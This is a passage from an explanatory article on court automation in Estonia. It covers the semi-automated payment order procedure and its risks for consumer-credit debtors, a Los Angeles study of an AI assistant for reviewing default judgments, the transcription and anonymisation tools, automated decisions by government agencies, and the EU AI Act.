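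The software applies a rule under which an unanswered claim becomes an enforceable debt. It does not compare the shop's account with Saar's, and it does not need to be trained on past judgments.

People still oversee some steps, including jurisdiction and the service of documents, so Härmand calls the procedure semi-automated. Service can require judgement, for example when it is unclear whether a debtor still lives at her registered address. Neither Härmand nor the AI Justice Atlas gives the share of orders that the system issues without human review. The code already permits the system to issue the final order without review, so the ministry's 2022 plan to make the procedure autonomous would mainly affect the earlier steps.

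### What the courts tell debtors

Härmand criticised the courts for not telling people that software was involved. When she checked in March 2023, the courts' website described the payment order procedure without saying that it was semi-automated, which a reader could work out only by "an educated guess". The AI Justice Atlas found the same omission in its March 2026 edition. Parties learn that their case is in an expedited procedure, but the official description does not mention that a computer helps to produce the decision.

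Härmand was partly concerned about whether other countries would recognise Estonian orders. EU countries generally recognise each other's judgments on trust and can refuse on only a few grounds, including a serious conflict with public policy and a failure to serve the defendant in time to arrange a defence. She argued that a judge might refuse to recognise a decision made with an AI system that did not meet standards of transparency and fairness. She gave no example of a court refusing an Estonian payment order for this reason, and such a refusal seems unlikely because the order is based on simple rules. A refusal because the defendant was not properly served is a more realistic risk.

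At a minimum, she wanted courts to state on their websites where they use automation or AI. For greater clarity, she also asked for information about training data and the main criteria a system applies. The request for training data makes sense for machine learning but not for payment orders, where a list of the conditions the software checks would be enough.

Such a notice would help Saar only if it also told her that the court had not examined the shop's evidence. The court would not have examined it even if a clerk had typed the order. For a debtor deciding whether to object, knowing this is probably more useful than knowing that a computer produced the document.

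### Undisputed claims that should have failed

A debtor may leave a claim undisputed because she owes the money, but also because she does not understand the letter or know that she has a defence. Automating undisputed claims can therefore be riskier than the parties' apparent agreement suggests. Estonian courts have run into this problem with consumer loans.

Suppose Saar had instead borrowed the €900 from a payday lender that never checked whether she could repay it. EU law requires lenders to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, and courts have to check that they did. The payment order procedure gives the court no way to check. The papers sent to Saar would not tell her whether the lender had made the assessment, so she might let the 15 days pass without realising she had grounds to object.

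As early as 2012, Estonian legal writers were asking whether a ruling by the EU Court of Justice meant the end of the payment order procedure or at least major changes to it, according to an analysis from the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026). The changes that followed were limited. Since 2018 the courts have had to refuse payment orders against consumers where the credit costs more than the law allows, or where the claim rests on standard terms with excessive late-payment interest. Software could check these limits from figures in the application, but whether a lender properly examined a borrower's finances is much harder to reduce to a figure.

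The courts eventually stopped processing payment orders for consumer credit, at least for the time being, according to an undated ERR News report, *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand, by then head of the civil division at Harju County Court, told ERR that lenders were lending to people who should not have received loans. By processing the claims, she said, "we're just creating more debtors". The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, promised to reform the procedure and spoke of using AI to screen loan applicants.

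Debt collectors objected that the suspension would hurt the people it was meant to protect. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, Argo Virkebau, whose group owns a collection agency, said that lawsuit fees cost the debtor about 20 times as much as payment order fees. He also expected his company's workload to increase tenfold. His point about cost is fair for borrowers whose loans were properly made, but a lawsuit might still be better for the others. Jonna Pechter, who runs the lender Bigbank, expected that courts would often let quick-loan companies recover only the sum they had lent, without interest.

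The Supreme Court has asked the EU Court of Justice about the same gap. It asked whether Estonia may bar its courts from checking creditworthiness in payment order cases, and whether the debtor's right to object makes up for the missing check. It also asked whether, if the answer to both is no, the courts must stop accepting consumer credit claims in this procedure. EU Law Radar, which lists the case as pending, cites a 2020 ruling that courts must make the check on their own initiative, and that the penalty for a careless lender cannot depend on the consumer raising the point in time. Given that ruling, a 15-day right to object seems unlikely to be enough.

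The software did not cause this problem, because a clerk applying the same rules would have issued the same orders, only more slowly. But automation made it easy to process such claims in large numbers without anyone reading a loan file.

### An audit of default judgments in Los Angeles

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how many Estonian payment orders rest on bad claims. The closest evidence comes from California. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where defendants respond in only 6 per cent of such cases. A creditor wins a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each file against more than a dozen legal requirements.

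The researchers took 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them. Law students checked each case against guidelines drawn up with the court's judges and attorneys. At least three students reviewed every case independently, and the majority view counted. They found that:

- 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit
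- 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum
- 32 per cent had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

Many of the debts in the last group may have been genuine, and the creditors could probably have fixed the paperwork. The 4 per cent is more troubling, although the sample is small and this amounts to only about eight cases. Human reviewers had let all of these errors through, so human review is not enough if the reviewer has only four minutes.

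The researchers then tested whether AI could help. Their "Default Assistant" used a language model to find the relevant passages in a case file, assess whether each legal requirement was met and quote the text supporting its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for a fact. For example, errors in checking the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62 per cent. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right.

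The experiment may overstate the benefit in a real court, because the students were new to the work and court staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. But the unassisted students also had a checklist and more time than staff usually get, so the real benefit could be larger. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should also show whether reviewers become careless once they are used to the tool.

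These findings come from California, and the error rates do not carry over to Estonia. Californian debt buyers have to file evidence, and the case files averaged about 55 pages. An Estonian creditor attaches no documents to a payment order application, so a similar assistant would have almost nothing to read. Estonia would first have to require the evidence, which would slow down a procedure that is attractive for its speed. The study still undermines the assumption that a claim is sound because nobody disputed it.

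### Salme, Krat and the plan for 2030

Estonian courts also use two AI tools that do not decide anything. One of them, Salme, is a speech recognition program that transcribes hearings with a delay of a few seconds. Before a hearing, staff enter the names of the people attending so that the program can tell their voices apart. The AI Justice Atlas gives its reported accuracy as about 92 per cent. If that figure refers to words, roughly one word in twelve is wrong, which could matter a great deal in testimony. Clerks review and correct the text.

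Krat, which is named after the same folklore creature as the government's kratts, removes personal data from judgments so that the courts can publish them. Early versions misidentified names, addresses and personal identification numbers, and handled indirect clues to people's identities poorly, so court staff had to check the results. The AI Justice Atlas reports that the error rate later fell, but gives no figure. Krat's mistakes could expose details of someone's private life, though they cannot change who wins a case.

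Härmand found that the courts had published little about either tool. The best information was in the procurement records, which described what the software should do but did not cover fundamental rights or how anyone would audit it.

The courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030 goes considerably further. In its first phase, AI would take over routine work such as translation, transcription and anonymisation, and help with drafting and fee calculation. In the second, it would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and prepare draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility.

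Software that analysed evidence and drafted decisions would be much closer to the robot judge reported in 2019 than anything the courts now use, but a judge would still have to adopt the draft. How much protection this gives depends on whether the judge has time to check it. The Los Angeles reviewers show how little a rushed check can catch.

Estonian judges are short of time. Civil matters in the county courts took an average of 129 days in 2025, after the sixth yearly increase in a row. In his annual report to parliament, *Ülevaade kohtukorralduse, õigusemõistmise ja seaduste ühetaolise kohaldamise kohta*, Kõve (2026) cited the large number of consumer credit cases as one example of the growing burden. He called a new level of digitalisation and the use of AI for simpler, high-volume work one of the keys to making the courts more efficient. He said a new team had started on this and that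 he expected a great deal from its work.

In the same speech, Kõve described a solution that needed very little technology. On a visit to Ireland, he had seen courts with older buildings and equipment deal with simple cases in short oral hearings. The judge gave brief reasons on the spot and wrote no judgment, and some cases took five minutes. Kõve found it embarrassing that this could be much more efficient than Estonia's digital procedure, and he asked parliament to consider something similar for simpler cases.

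### Automated decisions outside the courts

Government agencies have gone further than the courts in letting computers decide individual cases. Estonia has no general law on automated decisions, so parliament authorises them field by field.

The Tax and Customs Board uses automated decisions to add businesses to the VAT register, remove them from it, and repay excess tax. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the Unemployment Insurance Fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. Automating refusals is the more significant step, because an applicant who is wrongly refused has much more reason to complain than one who gets what she asked for. The fund's automated decisions include information on how to contest them.

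Estonian courts have generally accepted this kind of automation. In a 2022 case before the Tallinn Administrative Court, claimants argued that the Environmental Agency had no legal basis for using AI in forestry decisions and that AI could not exercise discretion. The agency replied that it had used no AI, only automated processing with criteria set by officials. The court found that the claimants' rights could be protected because unclear cases could move to a full procedure with human involvement. In a 2023 case about school places, the same court held that an authority remains responsible for the instructions it gives its software.

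The Justice Ministry proposed general rules to protect fundamental rights and make the use of algorithms in public administration more transparent. The proposal led to bill 634 SE, an amendment to the law on administrative procedure, but by 2023 the bill had stalled in parliament, according to Härmand. Nyman-Metcalf still describes general rules for automated decisions as a planned reform under the government's AI strategy for 2024 to 2026. Meanwhile, the ordinary safeguards of administrative law apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

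The main new rules for AI in the courts come from the EU. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025. The March 2026 edition of the AI Justice Atlas listed the duties for high-risk systems among the rules yet to take effect. The high-risk class includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

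Härmand, writing while the Act was still a draft, expected any AI used in the judiciary to count as high-risk. But the final text excludes purely supporting tasks such as anonymising judgments, so Krat should be exempt from the strictest duties, and Salme may be too. Those duties would probably apply to the tools planned for the second phase of the courts' development plan, which would analyse evidence and draft decisions. The payment order software, the only one of these systems that already issues enforceable court decisions, is likely to fall outside the Act because the Act's definition of AI does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.
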